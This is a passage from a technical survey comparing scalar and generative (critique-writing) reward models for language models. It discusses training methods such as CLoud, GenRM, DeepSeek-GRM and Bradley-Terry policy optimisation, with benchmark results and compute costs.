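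Other cases are less clear-cut. For a wrong solution to a problem about collecting tennis balls, GenRM-CoT's average score over 32 critiques was 0.33, as it would be if about ten of them had wrongly accepted the solution. The scalar verifier gave the same solution 0.94. With only one critique, GenRM-CoT could easily have accepted it too.

Averaging works if most critiques are right and their mistakes are independent. If each critique has a 70% chance of reaching the right verdict, a majority of 15 independent critiques will be right about 95% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 21% of the time, so extra critiques make the result worse. Extra critiques also don't help much with shared mistakes, such as a misreading of the problem that appears in nearly every critique.

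GenRM-CoT improved steadily as the number of critiques grew. On GSM8K, averaging the scores from two critiques was enough to beat a single critique written by always choosing the most likely token. On college mathematics, even one critique could beat the scalar verifier, so GenRM-CoT's lead there doesn't depend entirely on averaging.

CLoud gained much less. It averages the reward head's scores:

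$$\bar{r}(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x,y,z_i)$$

With up to 16 critiques, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs rose by at most 0.70 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.49 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Most other categories didn't improve, and neither did best-of-N results on ArenaHard.

Ankner and colleagues then grouped the reasoning pairs by response length, using the number of sentences as a rough count of reasoning steps. Only pairs with one or two steps improved consistently. With longer responses, accuracy fell after eight critiques. One possible explanation is that the model's critiques of long solutions are wrong more often than right, as in the 40% case above, but the researchers don't test this.

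The two models also judge different kinds of text. GenRM judges mathematical solutions, which either contain an error or don't, so another critique is another chance to find one. CLoud judges chat responses, which may differ mainly in style, so another critique may add nothing. GenRM's developers also filtered out training critiques with wrong verdicts, and CLoud's didn't. Zhang and colleagues predicted that CLoud would therefore write poor critiques on reasoning tasks, and the critique that accepted −1 is an example of this kind of failure.

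### How fair were the comparisons?

CLoud and its scalar baseline both learned from the 405-billion-parameter model's preferences on the same pairs of responses, but CLoud also learned from that model's detailed comments on both responses. Some of CLoud's advantage may therefore come from this extra information and not depend on writing a critique before scoring.

A better control would be a scalar model trained to imitate the same critiques but made to score responses without writing any. Ankner and colleagues don't include one. Such a model might perform well, since Yang and colleagues' text loss improved a scalar model that wrote nothing before scoring. The experiment in which CLoud skipped its second stage shows that the critiques affect the score, but not how much better CLoud is than a scalar model with the same supervision.

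The best-of-N test has another weakness because the 405-billion-parameter model was also the judge. Both reward models learned from its labels, but CLoud also learned from its comments, so CLoud may have picked responses that suited this judge. RewardBench doesn't have this problem because its labels come from elsewhere, and CLoud's lead was larger there.

GenRM's comparison is limited in a different way, because its scalar baseline isn't a Bradley-Terry model. The baseline learns to predict whether a solution was labeled correct or incorrect, using an ordinary classification loss, so its score estimates the probability that the solution is correct. A Bradley-Terry model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions might have ranked solutions similarly, but the paper doesn't test one with a reward head. GenRM clearly beat a DPO verifier, which uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but that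 verifier is one of the implicit models whose weaknesses Razin and colleagues documented.

GenRM's results come from problems with checkable answers, where a written check has an obvious use. This limits what they show about the usual reward models in RLHF. They provide no direct evidence about human preferences between, say, two polite emails.

The scalar verifier wasn't poorly tuned. Zhang and colleagues tried six learning rates for it, along with three settings for weight decay and four for dropout, both of which limit overfitting. They mention only three learning rates for GenRM.

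The difference in computation is much larger. To choose among 32 solutions, the scalar verifier reads each one once, while GenRM-CoT writes 32 critiques of each, or 1,024 in total. If a problem and its solution take 300 tokens and each critique takes another 300, the scalar verifier processes 300 tokens per solution and GenRM-CoT processes 9,900, or 33 times as many. Writing is also slower than reading, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time.

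The same applies to the result on MATH. Choosing from five solutions instead of 32 means writing 27 fewer solutions, but GenRM-CoT writes 160 critiques to make that choice. A developer could instead use that computation to write more solutions for the scalar verifier to choose from, so a comparison at equal computation could give a different result.

### Critiques without a stronger teacher

CLoud learned from a model with at least five times as many parameters. This makes the method hard to apply to the most capable models, which have no stronger model to learn from. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to both CLoud and GenRM in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*. Zhang and colleagues say that GenRM needs no stronger model, since Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions and the critiques. Both claims are defensible, because Gemini was criticising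 its own work but was stronger than the Gemma models that learned from its critiques.

Yu and colleagues propose Critic-RM, which learns from its own critiques. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes ten critiques of each response, each with a grade from 1 to 10. The researchers keep a pair only if the chosen response has a higher average grade than the rejected one. The same model then either summarises the critiques or ranks them and keeps the best two. Training focuses first on writing critiques and gradually shifts towards scoring, which uses a reward head and the Bradley-Terry loss, as in CLoud.

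Yu and colleagues retrained a scalar model and CLoud on the same preference data and starting model. The scalar model scored 86.4 on RewardBench and CLoud scored 87.6, or 88.5 when averaging 32 critiques. The 1.2-point gain from a single critique is far below the 5.84 points that Ankner and colleagues found at the same size. Yu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to CLoud's unrefined critiques, though a stronger baseline may also have left less room for improvement. They put the original 70-billion-parameter CLoud at about 82.8, below their scalar model, which writes no critique. Better data and an instruction-tuned starting model apparently made more difference than the critique.

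The two versions of Critic-RM scored 89.6 and 90.5 with one critique. Much of the lead over the scalar model came from safety, where they scored 94.5 and 94.1, compared with 83.8 for the scalar model. The instructions for writing safety critiques may have helped. They state that the better response shouldn't answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, which is very close to what RewardBench's safety pairs test.

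Critic-RM also offers some evidence that writing a critique first makes a model less sensitive to formatting, a question *reWordBench* left open. Yu and colleagues reformatted the wrong solutions in RewardBench's mathematics pairs to present the final answer in the same format as the correct ones. The scalar model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.9%, while the two versions of Critic-RM lost only 0.7 and 0.4 points. This was a single change to one set of problems, but the result is consistent with critiques making the score depend more on the mathematics.

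Ankner and colleagues wanted human critiques but used the large model's as a substitute. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses human critiques. It extracts the criteria that people applied and reuses them on data that has only preference labels, where they help judge the quality of the model's own critiques. This goes further than Critic-RM's filter, which checks whether the grades agree with the human label and so can keep a critique that reaches the right grade for a bad reason. The paper reports consistent improvements on seven reward-model benchmarks.

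## How are reward models trained to reason with reinforcement learning?

CLoud, GenRM and Critic-RM learn to write critiques by imitation, so they never learn which critiques to avoid. If a critique ends in a verdict, a program can check the verdict against the preference label, and training can then make critiques with correct verdicts more likely and the others less likely.

### Learning from wrong verdicts

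Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) compared imitation with this approach in *Generative Reward Models*. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to read two responses, write out its reasoning and name the better one. They then sorted the critiques by whether the verdict matched the label.

Fine-tuning the model on the critiques that reached the right verdict barely changed its accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, which went from 67.8% to 67.4%. The model already tended to write critiques like these, so it probably learned little from imitating them.

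The researchers also used the critiques with wrong verdicts, by training with DPO. Each example contains two critiques of the same pair of responses, $z_w$ with the right verdict $v_w$ and $z_l$ with the wrong verdict $v_l$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(z_w, v_w \mid x, y_1, y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_w, v_w \mid x, y_1, y_2)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(z_l, v_l \mid x, y_1, y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_l, v_l \mid x, y_1, y_2)}\right)$$

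The DPO loss here is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to pairs of critiques instead of pairs of responses. DPO training raised the judge's accuracy on the held-out pairs to 73.9%, about the same as a scalar model trained on the same data. On RewardBench, the trained judge scored 81.9%, compared with 77.8% for the untrained judge. Each of the judge's results is a majority vote over 32 critiques, so the judge used far more computation than the scalar model.

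In one example, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One response names two, and the other names three. The untrained judge chooses the longer list because it is more detailed. The DPO-trained judge also mentions the extra detail but chooses the shorter list, citing the user's request for two.

A judge's performance also depends on who writes its training critiques. Mahan and colleagues gave a model the label and had it write a justification. A judge trained on these justifications did as well as the DPO version on held-out pairs, but worse than the untrained judge on RewardBench. A judge trained on GPT-4's critiques scored only 62.9% on held-out pairs, and further rounds of training on its own critiques raised this to 71.7%. Mahan and colleagues suspect that a judge generalises poorly when it learns from text unlike its own. Ankner and colleagues gave the same reason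 for needing CLoud's second stage.

Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch by sampling new critiques from the current model throughout training. It can improve accuracy much more than imitation does. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), training a 4-billion-parameter judge to imitate its own successful critiques raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 60.7%, while GRPO raised it to 83.2%.

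### One recipe, step by step

DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter model from *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, is a good example of how GRPO trains a judge. For each prompt in the preference data, training goes through four steps:

1. The model reads the prompt and its candidate responses. It writes principles for judging them, then critiques, then a score from 1 to 10 for each response. It does this four times.
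2. A program extracts the scores. An output earns a reward of +1 if the response labelled best has the highest score outright, and −1 otherwise.
3. GRPO normalises the four rewards by their mean and standard deviation.
4. The update makes the tokens of outputs with a positive result more likely and those of outputs with a negative result less likely, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

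If three of the four outputs pick the right response, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each right output gets a normalized reward of 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every normalized reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that example. The developers therefore removed examples that a smaller model had judged correctly in all three attempts.

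Every token in an output gets the same credit, so a critique that reaches the right verdict for a wrong reason receives the same reward as a sound one.

Before reinforcement learning, the developers fine-tuned the model on critiques that reached the correct verdict, much as Mahan and colleagues did. Reinforcement learning then raised its average accuracy on four benchmarks from 68.8% to 69.9%. Without this fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 66.1% to 68.7%, so most of the model's ability to judge didn't depend on copying examples.

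The model writes its own principles for judging responses because different requests need different ones. Writing principles isn't enough to improve judgement, though. When the researchers had GPT-4o write them before judging RewardBench's harder chat pairs, its accuracy went from 76.1% to 75.9%. Keeping only the principles that had led to correct verdicts raised it to 77.8%, but this selection used the test pairs' labels. Reinforcement learning makes a similar selection during training, when the labels are legitimately available. Removing the principles from DeepSeek-GRM lowered its average from 69.9% to 67.5%.

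**Voting.** DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same responses several times, writing new principles each time, and add up the scores. Thirty-two scores from 1 to 10 give a total between 32 and 320, which can separate responses that would tie on a single score. Average accuracy was 67.9% with one sampled output, 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. A single output generated by always choosing the most likely token reached 69.9%, so the gain from 32 samples over that baseline was 1.1 points. The best result, 72.8%, came from adding a second, scalar reward model that predicts which outputs have the right verdict and discards the worse half.

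The developers also trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry model from the same base model with compatible data. It averaged 68.6%, 1.3 points below DeepSeek-GRM, but the gaps on some benchmarks were much larger and went in both directions. On RMB, which tests helpfulness and harmlessness, DeepSeek-GRM scored 69.0% and the scalar model 57.9%. On questions with checkable answers, the scalar model led by 66.7% to 59.8%.

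### What RM-R1, RRM and J1 change

Three other projects published in May 2025 also reward the judge for correct verdicts, but they differ in how it learns to reason and what it writes.

RM-R1, from Chen and colleagues, adds a fixed procedure in which the judge first classifies the request as chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes a weighted list of criteria and compares the two responses against it. For a question about sickle-cell disease symptoms, it weighted accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%, then rejected a response that listed symptoms not typical of the disease. For reasoning tasks, it solves the problem itself before judging which response is better. The instruction-tuned versions first learn to imitate about 8,700 judgements written by stronger models and are then trained with GRPO.

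Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but it produced most of the improvement on RewardBench. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 85.8 before this training, and reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 89.5. Adding the criteria and the classification step raised it to 90.8, and having the model imitate the stronger models' judgements before reinforcement learning raised it to 91.4. Imitation may have helped more with stability, since the reward dropped sharply near the end of training in a 14-billion-parameter version without it.

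*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trains its judges, called RRMs, without example judgements. They start from models that had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and are then trained with GRPO on about 420,000 preference pairs. After training, the 32-billion-parameter judge rechecked its earlier steps more often, with words such as "wait" appearing in more of its outputs.

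In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta change the training tasks by turning prompts with and without checkable answers into judging tasks with a known correct verdict. They train pairwise and pointwise versions. The judges learned to outline criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck the responses against them.

The table compares each judge's main result with a baseline. The J1 figures come from *Reward Reasoning Model* and cover questions on general knowledge, mathematics and science.

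| Judge | Test | Judge's score | Baseline's score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | Four benchmarks | 69.9 | 68.6 | Scalar model |
| RM-R1, 32B | RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB | 81.2 | 77.4 | Same data, verdict only |
| RRM, 32B | RewardBench | 91.2 | 90.4 | Same data, verdict only |
| J1, 8B, with 32 votes | Checkable questions | 66.7 | 56.9 | Untrained Llama, 8B |

The RM-R1 and RRM rows best isolate the effect of reasoning, because their baselines learned from the same preference pairs and kept their language-modelling heads. RRM's small overall lead comes mainly from RewardBench's reasoning pairs, where it scored 98.3 and the verdict-only judge scored 90.9. On the harder chat pairs, RRM scored 81.1, below the judge's 85.1. J1's lead is the hardest to interpret, because its baseline had neither J1's training nor its votes.

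### What pairwise judging costs

RM-R1 and RRM are pairwise judges. Comparing two responses side by side makes small differences easier to spot, but comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 judgements, or 9,900 if each pair is judged in both orders to cancel any bias towards the response shown first. Each judgement may involve hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning. A pointwise judge scores each response separately, so it needs only 100 judgements.

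DeepSeek-GRM falls between the two. Its developers call it pointwise because it gives each response its own score, and it can score a single response. But when it reads several responses together, each score may depend on the other responses.

Developers who want only the best response can run a knockout tournament. Each comparison eliminates one response, so 100 responses need 99 comparisons. *Reward Reasoning Model* tested knockouts and Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, with eight solutions to each mathematics problem. The 32-billion-parameter judge reached 90.0% with a knockout and 90.3% with Elo ratings.

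A knockout tournament doesn't suit GRPO as well, because GRPO needs a reward for every response. To train a policy, the RRM paper samples eight responses per prompt, matches each with four random opponents and converts the results into Elo ratings. That takes 32 comparisons, more than the 28 needed to compare every pair once. Using four opponents per response saves comparisons only when there are ten or more responses.

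*Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new response with three earlier ones, which takes about 300 comparisons for 100 responses. Win rates would be unfair because some responses face stronger opponents than others, so the system estimates each response's strength with the Bradley-Terry model. This is close to the model's original use in contests where the same players compete repeatedly.

The DeepSeek paper acknowledges that generative reward models are also much less efficient than scalar ones of the same size, which hinders their large-scale use in reinforcement learning. In April 2025 it still listed that use as future work. For systems that must score many responses quickly, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) suggests lightweight models or cascades of checks.

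### Training a pointwise judge from pairs

A pointwise judge, which scores one response at a time, takes less compute to use than a pairwise judge but is harder to train with reinforcement learning. Preference labels only identify which of two responses is better, so they don't show whether a particular score, such as a 7, was right.

*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) solves this by comparing groups of scores. For each labelled pair, the judge reads the chosen and rejected responses separately and writes four critiques of each, every one ending in a score. A critique of the chosen response earns +1 if its score is above the rejected group's average, and −1 otherwise. A critique of the rejected response earns +1 if its score is below the chosen group's average.

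Suppose the chosen response gets scores of 8, 7, 5 and 8, which average 7, and the rejected one gets 6, 4, 7 and 5, which average 5.5. The critiques that gave the chosen response 5 and the rejected response 7 are penalised, and the other six are rewarded. GRPO then normalises the rewards within each group. The full method also requires a wider gap when labellers strongly preferred one response.

Song and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model on the same 21,000 pairs, starting from the same 32-billion-parameter base model. Averaged over RM-Bench and JudgeBench, their pointwise judge scored 77.1, a pairwise judge 77.7 and a scalar Bradley-Terry model 71.6. The pairwise judge beat the pointwise judge on RM-Bench but not on JudgeBench. The pointwise judge tied two responses in 8.2% of cases when it judged each once, and averaging eight scores reduced this to 0.47%.

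In policy training with eight responses per prompt, the pointwise judge needed eight judgements, while RRM needed 32. Scoring took 210 seconds per training step with the pointwise judge, compared with 560 with RM-R1. The judge took 22 hours longer to train, but training the policy took 61 hours less.

Song and colleagues also tried using the Bradley-Terry formula itself as the reward. They paired every score $a$ for the chosen response with every score $b$ for the rejected one and averaged $\sigma(a - b)$ over all the pairs to estimate the preference. Each critique's reward was its average contribution to this estimate. Training collapsed as the scores drifted towards the extremes, because this reward keeps rising as the gap between scores widens, even when the order is already right. GRPO makes this worse by dividing by the standard deviation, which turns tiny differences in reward into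 full-sized updates. The +1 and −1 rewards avoid this by giving no credit for a wider gap than required.

### Putting the reasoning inside the Bradley-Terry formula

Despite that failure, the Bradley-Terry formula can be used with a model that writes before scoring. CLoud already did this, but it fixed the text of its critiques before applying the preference loss. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, use the preference loss to train the reasoning as well.

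Their model reads one response $y$, writes its reasoning $o$ and, like GenRM-CoT, uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. The same response can lead to many different pieces of reasoning, so its strength is the average over all of them:

$$p(y) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[P(\text{Yes} \mid y, o)\big], \qquad P(y_c \succ y_r) = \frac{p(y_c)}{p(y_c) + p(y_r)}.$$

This is the original Bradley-Terry model, with $p(y)$ in place of the strength $e^{r(x,y)}$. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the preference, as usual. The difficulty is that nobody can average over every possible piece of reasoning, so the method estimates the slope of the loss from four samples per response. That slope is

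$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\frac{p(y_r)}{p(y_c)+p(y_r)}\,\big(\nabla \log p(y_c) - \nabla \log p(y_r)\big).$$

As in a scalar model, the fraction is the probability the model gives to the wrong outcome, so it shrinks the updates for pairs the model already gets right.

Suppose the "Yes" probabilities are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 for the chosen response and 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the rejected one. The averages are 0.5 and 0.25, so the predicted preference is 0.67 and the fraction is 0.33. For each response, a piece of reasoning is weighted in proportion to its "Yes" probability. Training makes the reasoning that led to 0.9 more likely, with 45% of the weight for the chosen response, and the reasoning that led to 0.4 less likely, with 40% of the weight for the rejected one.

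Feng and colleagues tested the parts of the method on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Helpful and harmless | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar Bradley-Terry | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
| Scalar, reading an untrained model's reasoning | 69.1 | 59.6 | 78.1 |
| Full method | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |
| Full method without the fraction | 59.1 | 58.5 | 62.1 |

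Reasoning from an untrained model added less than a point, so most of the improvement came from training the reasoning. Without the fraction, the method did worse than the scalar model on all three tests. This may also help explain the collapse that Song and colleagues saw, since their Bradley-Terry reward did not shrink the updates once a pair was in the right order.

The two papers report conflicting results for ordinary GRPO judges. Feng and colleagues found them much worse than scalar models. They blame the reward, which is 1 for agreeing with the label and 0 otherwise, and which they say ignores how preferences work. With ordinary GRPO, their 7-billion-parameter pairwise judge scored 53.7% on mathematics, barely above chance, compared with 85.4% for their own method. But Song and colleagues used similar all-or-nothing rewards at 32 billion parameters and beat a scalar model trained on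 the same pairs. Their base model could already reason at length, whereas Feng's team started from smaller instruction-tuned models and gave them no example judgements. GRPO has little to reinforce when a judge rarely writes a usable verdict, so the starting model may matter as much as the reward.

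## Are reward models that write text more accurate than scalar ones?

When trained on the same preference data, a reward model that reasons in writing is usually a few points more accurate than a scalar one, mainly on mathematics and code. But scalar models trained on far more data have scored higher than any of the writing models compared here.

A fair comparison would keep the base model, the preference data, any extra supervision and the computation the same. The base model alone can matter more than the choice between scalar and generative. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained two scalar models on the same 26 million preference pairs, starting from different base models with 8 billion parameters each. The one built on Llama averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, and the one built on Qwen averaged 79.3. Extra supervision is easy to overlook. CLoud, for example,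 was trained on a larger model's critiques, but its scalar baseline was not. Computation is the hardest to equalise, because writing a judgement can take a hundred times as much of it as producing a score.

### Generative models that don't write

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) comes close to holding all four fixed, but its generative model writes no critique. The model reads both responses in one prompt and outputs "A" or "B". The researchers trained it and a scalar model from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 400,000 preference pairs. The table shows accuracy in percent. The middle two rows are variants the researchers also trained.

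| Model | Similar data | RewardBench | Helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Scalar with Yang and colleagues' text loss | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| Generative with label smoothing | 67.9 | 80.7 | 79.5 |
| Generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |

The plain scalar model scored 2.5 points higher than the plain generative model on data like the training data, but 5.9 points lower on RewardBench. The pattern was the same with a 3-billion-parameter Llama. The text loss narrowed the gap at 8 billion parameters but lowered all three scores at 3 billion, so it isn't a reliable fix.

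The generative model's lead on RewardBench can't come from written reasoning. It may come from processing both responses together, or from starting with a trained language-modelling head instead of a random reward head. Wang and colleagues suggest that the longer and more varied prompts make the task harder to overfit, but they don't test this separately.

GRAM, their full method, adds a stage before the preference training. The model practises writing pairs of responses to a prompt, without being told which is better. The preference training then uses label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the preferred response at 90% instead of 100%. If $d$ is the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the other, the loss works out as

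$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(d) + \varepsilon d, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1.$$

The smoothed loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on the score gap d. It is lowest when σ(d) = 0.9, so training stops widening the gap at that point. Smoothing alone added only 0.7 points on RewardBench, which suggests that most of GRAM's further gain comes from training it to write responses.

### The same preferences, with and without a critique

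*HelpSteer3-Preference* compares scalar models with generative ones that write critiques. Its dataset has about 40,000 comparisons, each judged by three to five people. The annotators included specialists in science, programming and 13 languages other than English. The researchers trained scalar models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and generative ones with reinforcement learning similar to DeepSeek-GRM's.

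The generative recipe failed when the researchers started from the same Llama model, but it worked when they started from a related 49-billion-parameter model that could already reason at length. They concluded that the method needs a model that thinks before responding. This fits the conflicting GRPO results of Song and colleagues, who started from a reasoning model, and Feng and colleagues, who didn't. But the requirement can't be general, because J1 improved an ordinary Llama model.

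The paper's main comparison is between the best scores of each kind: 82.4% against 84.2% on RM-Bench, and 73.7% against 75.1% on JudgeBench, with the generative models ahead on both. Those four scores come from models trained on different parts of the dataset. Matching the training data gives a clearer picture:

| Training data | RM-Bench, scalar | RM-Bench, generative | JudgeBench, scalar | JudgeBench, generative |
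|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 78.5 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 75.1 |
| English parts | 79.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| Multilingual part | 82.4 | 84.2 | 69.4 | 72.3 |
| An older dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 72.0 |

The generative model scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, and its average lead across all eight was about 3 points. The difference depends heavily on the subject. With the multilingual training data, the generative model scored 91.9% on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs, compared with 82.4% for the scalar model. On code it scored 74.7%, compared with 66.8%, but on chat it scored lower than the scalar model, with 77.2% compared with 86.2%.

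This is hard to interpret because the base models differ, and the 49-billion-parameter model had already learned to reason before it was trained on preferences. Song and colleagues found a 5.5-point lead for a pointwise writing judge, which is clearer evidence because both of their models had the same base.

Neither study gives the two kinds of model equal computation. HelpSteer3 estimates that one written judgement takes more than 100 times as much computation as one scalar score. Averaging 32 judgements raised the best generative scores to 85.5% and 78.6%, but took more than 3,000 times as much computation as a scalar score. The paper describes generative models as much less practical for RLHF but useful for small evaluations.

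### How far more data can take a scalar model

A few tens of thousands of comparisons may be too few to show how accurate a scalar model can be. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and put most of their effort into cleaning them.

Human annotators first checked a small set of pairs, using search engines to check factual claims and software to run code. The researchers trained a reward model, tested it on the human-checked pairs and searched the unchecked data for pairs similar to those it had judged wrongly. Several language models then labelled those pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

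The remaining tens of millions of pairs went through an automatic check. The researchers asked the language models to relabel a pair only if the best reward model so far disagreed with its original label. A separate reward model trained only on human-checked pairs also had to agree with the label. In the end, they kept 26 million pairs.

Eight scalar models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, were trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. An experimental 8-billion-parameter version, which also learned from discarded pairs with the preferred and rejected responses swapped, averaged 88.6 over seven benchmarks. The best earlier open scalar model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. The experimental model also scored higher than the 70-billion-parameter version of J1, with 96.0% against 82.7% on RM-Bench and 83.4% against 60.0% on JudgeBench.

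Cleaning the data helped more than adding to it. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the first small dataset, while about 290,000 cleaned pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter one. In a smaller experiment, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3.

This is strong evidence that a reward model can judge much more accurately in a single forward pass than earlier scalar models did. It doesn't show that scalar models learn better from the same data, because the generative models in the comparison had far fewer pairs and different base models. The training labels also came partly from generative judging. Language-model annotators repeatedly judged the difficult pairs, and the scalar models learned from the combined verdicts. A developer can do this work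 once, during labelling, instead of every time the reward model scores a response.

Written reasoning still did better on some tasks. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, set to its highest effort, scored 86.2% without being trained as a reward model. It beat the experimental scalar model 89.8% to 78.6% on reasoning and 100% to 85.7% on code. The scalar model led 79.9% to 67.5% on knowledge and by a small margin on mathematics. Since o3-mini dates from early 2025, newer reasoning models would probably score higher.

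### Learning from people's reasons

Another way to improve the data is to record why people preferred a response. The HelpSteer3 annotators wrote a sentence or two explaining each choice, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses such explanations to train a judge. The method rewards the judge for a correct verdict and adds a bonus if its critique makes the same main points as the human's:

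$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda B & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

Here $B$ is 1 if the two critiques are similar enough and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bonus. To measure similarity, GPT-5-mini extracts the main points from both critiques and calculates an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's points that match the human's with the share of the human's points that the judge found. If the human makes two points and the judge makes three, including both of the human's, F1 is 0.8 and the judge gets the bonus. If the judge's three points include only one of the human's, F1 is 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5.

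Most preference datasets contain no written reasons, so the researchers trained a second model to read a critique and predict its reward. They used this model's predictions for those of their 164,000 pairs that had no human critique, and kept retraining it as the judge's critiques changed. Giving the reward only on pairs with human critiques was simpler, but did worse than ignoring the critiques.

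On seven benchmarks, the bonus raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter judge from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, but that doesn't match the seven scores it lists.

The paper also compares models of different sizes and concludes that generative reward models benefit more from size than scalar ones do. The table shows average accuracy on the seven benchmarks. The generative models all started from reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

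| Model | 7 or 8 billion | 32 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scalar model listed | 68.7 | not listed | 71.8 |
| RM-R1 | 57.6 | 70.4 | not listed |
| Judge trained on human critiques | 63.4 | 73.0 | not listed |
| Base model, prompted as a judge | 52.1 | 66.7 | not listed |

At the small size, the scalar models score clearly higher. The 70-billion-parameter scalar model scores only 3.1 points above the best small one. The judge trained on human critiques gains 9.6 points between 7 and 32 billion parameters, which puts it ahead of the large scalar model.

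But the base model gained 14.6 points over the same range without any training as a judge. The steep improvement may therefore be due more to the weakness of the 7-billion-parameter base model than to a general property of generative reward models. The two scalar models also came from different developers, who used different data. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama models on identical data, their scalar scores rose from 72.3 at 1 billion parameters to 77.1 at 3 billion and 85.8 at 8 billion. Scalar models can evidently gain a lot from size too, though nobody in these studies trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the Skywork data.

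### The newest results

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that lists the differences between two responses, separates those that matter from those that don't (such as length), turns the important ones into criteria, and applies the criteria before giving a verdict. A much larger Qwen model wrote the example judgements for the judge's first stage of training. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the judge for correct verdicts based on the right differences. Rewarding only correct verdicts lowered accuracy on RM-Bench from 73.5% to 71.8%, while the full reward raised it to 76.1%.

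According to the abstract, the model surpasses all open-source reward models on RewardBench and RM-Bench. However, the newest scalar model in the paper's table dates from 2024. The table omits Skywork-Reward-V2, although the paper cites it as a source of training data. A scalar Skywork model built on the same Qwen3-8B base scores higher on both benchmarks, and so does one with only 1.7 billion parameters.

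F/S-RM, the model from Wu and colleagues that can answer with one token or reason first, also has a version built on Qwen3-8B. This makes it possible to compare four results with the base model held fixed:

| Reward model on Qwen3-8B | Preference pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar | 26 million | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| F/S-RM, fast mode (one token) | 20,000 | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 |
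| F/S-RM, slow mode (reasons first) | 20,000 | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |
| RIGHTDIFF, reasons first | 55,000 | 86.1 | 76.1 | not reported |

F/S-RM uses the same network whether or not it reasons before scoring, so the difference between its two modes is good evidence that writing helps. Reasoning first raised the average over the three benchmarks from 77.6 to 84.2. The comparison isn't perfect, because the reinforcement learning stage trained only the slow mode, which reasons first.

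The scalar Skywork model averaged 83.2, one point below the slow mode, despite training on 1,300 times as many preference pairs. Written reasoning seems to substitute for a lot of preference data, at least when the base model can already reason. But the standard Skywork model built on Llama, which the F/S-RM paper leaves out, scores higher than the slow mode, averaging 89.7 on the same three benchmarks.

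### Which is better for the same computation?

A written judgement may be more accurate than a scalar score but still be a poor use of computation. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of reward model on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote up to 128 solutions to each problem, and the reward model helped choose the final answer. The compute budget covered writing the solutions and checking them.

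The scalar reward model had 1.5 billion parameters and used the Bradley-Terry loss. The generative one, Heimdall, had 32 billion parameters and wrote a long check of each solution.

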